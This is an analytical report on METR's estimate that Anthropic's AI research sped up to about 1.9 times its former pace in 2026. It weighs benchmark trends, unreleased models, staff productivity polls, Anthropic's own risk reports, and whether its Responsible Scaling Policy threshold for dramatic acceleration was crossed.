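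METR also had some independence, because it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it free access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had reason to welcome a report of rapid progress but also to avoid one that might alarm regulators.

### What unreleased models add

METR had data on three recent models that Anthropic had not released, and the record was much harder to interpret without them. Anthropic finished training the models in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

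Anthropic had earlier fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of eight of its leading models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April but did not release generally, scored 5.8 points above the line. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about one point above it. One reasonable reading of these scores is that Mythos was a single step up and the underlying pace had not changed.

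The following comparison shows why Mythos alone couldn't settle the question. It assumes that the old trend was 13.6 points a year and that a faster trend would have been 1.9 times that since October 2025:

| Date | Points above the old trend after a single step | Points above the old trend at 1.9 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| July 2026 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| October 2026 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

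The two explanations predict almost the same score in April but clearly different scores by October. Telling them apart in October required access to the company's best model at that time, because a public model six months behind would not have settled the question.

Anthropic had already estimated in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical report released with the model, that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, but the difference is small compared with the error range. The newer models matter more for the shape of the trend. A single jump also raises the slope of a line drawn through the data, so a slope 1.7 times the old one doesn't by itself show that progress is continuing at a faster pace.

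Public data for the whole industry appeared to show steady progress. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best ECI score had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, about the same rate as in its earlier estimate. This doesn't contradict METR, because Epoch AI's figure covers a longer period and all companies, and leaves out models that only their developers have tested. But someone who relied on the best public index in September would have found only one acceleration, in 2024.

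### Twelvefold productivity

Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates than METR did. In informal Slack polls in October, people who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

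The second reason is a strong one. Suppose the figure of 12 is correct, and research labour and computing power for experiments combine as in the substitution formula, with equal weight. If computing power stays the same, 12 times as much labour makes research 3 times as fast with ρ = −0.2, 2.4 times with ρ = −0.5 and 1.8 times with ρ = −1. So the staff could be right about their own work even if Anthropic as a whole progressed only about twice as fast.

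There are also good reasons to think the staff overestimated. In a trial by METR (2025), experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it made them faster. The trial used models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much the models of late 2026 help, but people may still be just as bad at judging their own speed. METR (2026) considers such misjudgement the most serious weakness of its own survey of technical workers, because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

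Anthropic's earlier surveys had the same problem. Staff who used AI heavily reported a median gain of twofold and a mean above threefold from Claude Opus 4.5. Hjalmar Wijk of METR suspected that these numbers were too high. A forum post by wunan quotes his argument that, taken at face value, they would mean even *AI 2027* had underestimated progress. This argument was weaker by late 2026, because METR's estimate had put Anthropic ahead of that scenario, but it was still reasonable to doubt the figure of 12.

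A few estimates use something other than people's impressions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that contributors merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He argued that if the code is as good and as concise as before, all the standard economic models imply that coding agents made each researcher more than twice as productive. In one common model, each activity keeps the same share of a researcher's time however productive it becomes. If coding took a third of the time, 8 times the code gives 8^(1/3), or 2, times the research.

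The assumption about quality is the weak point, because AI can easily produce longer code than a person would for the same purpose, or code that nobody would previously have bothered to write. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with him, and that Claude had checked his mathematics but no other person had.

*My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from shortly before the Mythos announcement, gives lower figures. It estimates that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic by the time the post was written. These figures cover only engineering, so the effect on overall progress would have been smaller.

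A controlled experiment would be much better than any of this. A company could assign the same researchers to work with and without AI and compare the results. The Decoder reports that METR thinks such an experiment would be extremely informative but hard to organise. As AI improved, the researchers would also lose more time when working without it. The experiment would measure the gain to those researchers, so somebody would still have to estimate how much that gain contributed to the company's next model.

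### What Anthropic had told the public

Anthropic published several of its own assessments during 2026. In a February risk report, it argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but not because of Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

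METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only the full automation of research, when AI could dangerously accelerate research well before that point. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which accounts for Anthropic's planned corrections, repeats this objection. By then the review was already out of date in one respect, because it did not cover Mythos Preview, which was more capable than Opus 4.6.

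The later assessments mostly came with numbers:

| 2026 | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Research much faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast |
| September | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times as fast, with no sustained doubling |
| Before November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| November | METR | 1.9 times on AECI, about 2 times overall |

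According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment by August because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. METR later compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

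Anthropic's claim in August could still have been literally true. The company compared the pace of its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR's figure of 2 compares the current pace with the past. METR estimates the effect of AI alone at 1.7 or 1.8 in October, when AI was probably helping more than in August. A reader who didn't notice the difference could think that Anthropic's pace had not doubled even with other causes included.

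The same ambiguity affects the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what safety measures the company will take as its AI becomes more capable. Crossing the threshold was supposed to require a response. In September Anthropic found no sustained doubling. In November Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of METR's report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

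If the test is a doubling, METR's central estimates fall just short when AI alone has to cause it, and are almost exactly at the threshold when any cause counts. The result also depends on how long a doubling has to last to be "sustained", and whether faster progress on well-specified tasks is enough. People could agree on all of METR's data and still answer these questions differently.

The measurement is also too imprecise to show reliably whether acceleration has crossed a threshold of 2. A company that responds as soon as a doubling is within the error range would already have acted on an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. One that waits until the whole interval is above 2 might need many more months of data, or a much larger acceleration. If the rule doesn't specify how certain the company has to be, the company will choose between these policies after it sees the result, when it has the most to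 lose from slowing down.

McCandlish, who is also the officer responsible for the policy, promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood in relation to the policy.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

The most direct alternative is that something other than AI sped up Anthropic's research. The company could have hired more or better researchers, or found a good training method that would have worked just as well without AI's help. METR had data on staff numbers and on who was responsible for which advances, but it still listed such causes among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. Ruling out computing power removes only one alternative, and the public can't check how well METR dealt with the others.

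An unusually slow baseline would also make the recent speed-up look larger than it is. METR thought Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually low. If the normal rate was 25% higher than METR measured, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

The public data suggest that the baseline was not that low. Almost all of METR's comparison period came after the break in April 2024, so Anthropic's recent pace is fast even compared with a period when the whole industry had already sped up. Anthropic's old trend of 13.6 points a year is also close to the 15 that Epoch AI found for the best models of all companies. This is a rough check because the two indices are not identical. Using 15 as the baseline would still leave a speed-up of about 1.7.

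A more serious problem is that AECI mostly covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Companies can train models directly on problems with checkable answers, so progress could speed up only on those problems. The same doubt applies to the first acceleration, because the three measures on which Epoch AI found it consist largely of programming and mathematics.

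If half of the work that matters is messy tasks, and progress on those kept its old pace, the average speed-up would be about 1.45 instead of 1.9. That is still an acceleration, but near the low end of METR's range. It might also be less likely to lead to further acceleration, since choosing research directions is one of the messier parts of AI research.

A benchmark index can overstate what AI can do and still give the right growth rate. For example, METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that recent AI agents produce and that pass a benchmark's automatic tests. If that share stays at a half, useful work grows as fast as the benchmark score. The score overstates growth only if the share is rising. To find out whether it is, researchers would have to repeat the same human review on successive models, which takes much more time than running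 an automatic test.

METR also gave reasons why its estimate could be too low. AECI had sometimes grown less than AI's effects in the real world, and automating more of the research could speed it up further. Some growth rates had also risen again recently, which a one-year average is slow to show. If progress had been 1.5 times the old rate for nine months and then 3.1 times the old rate for the last three, the average would still have been 1.9.
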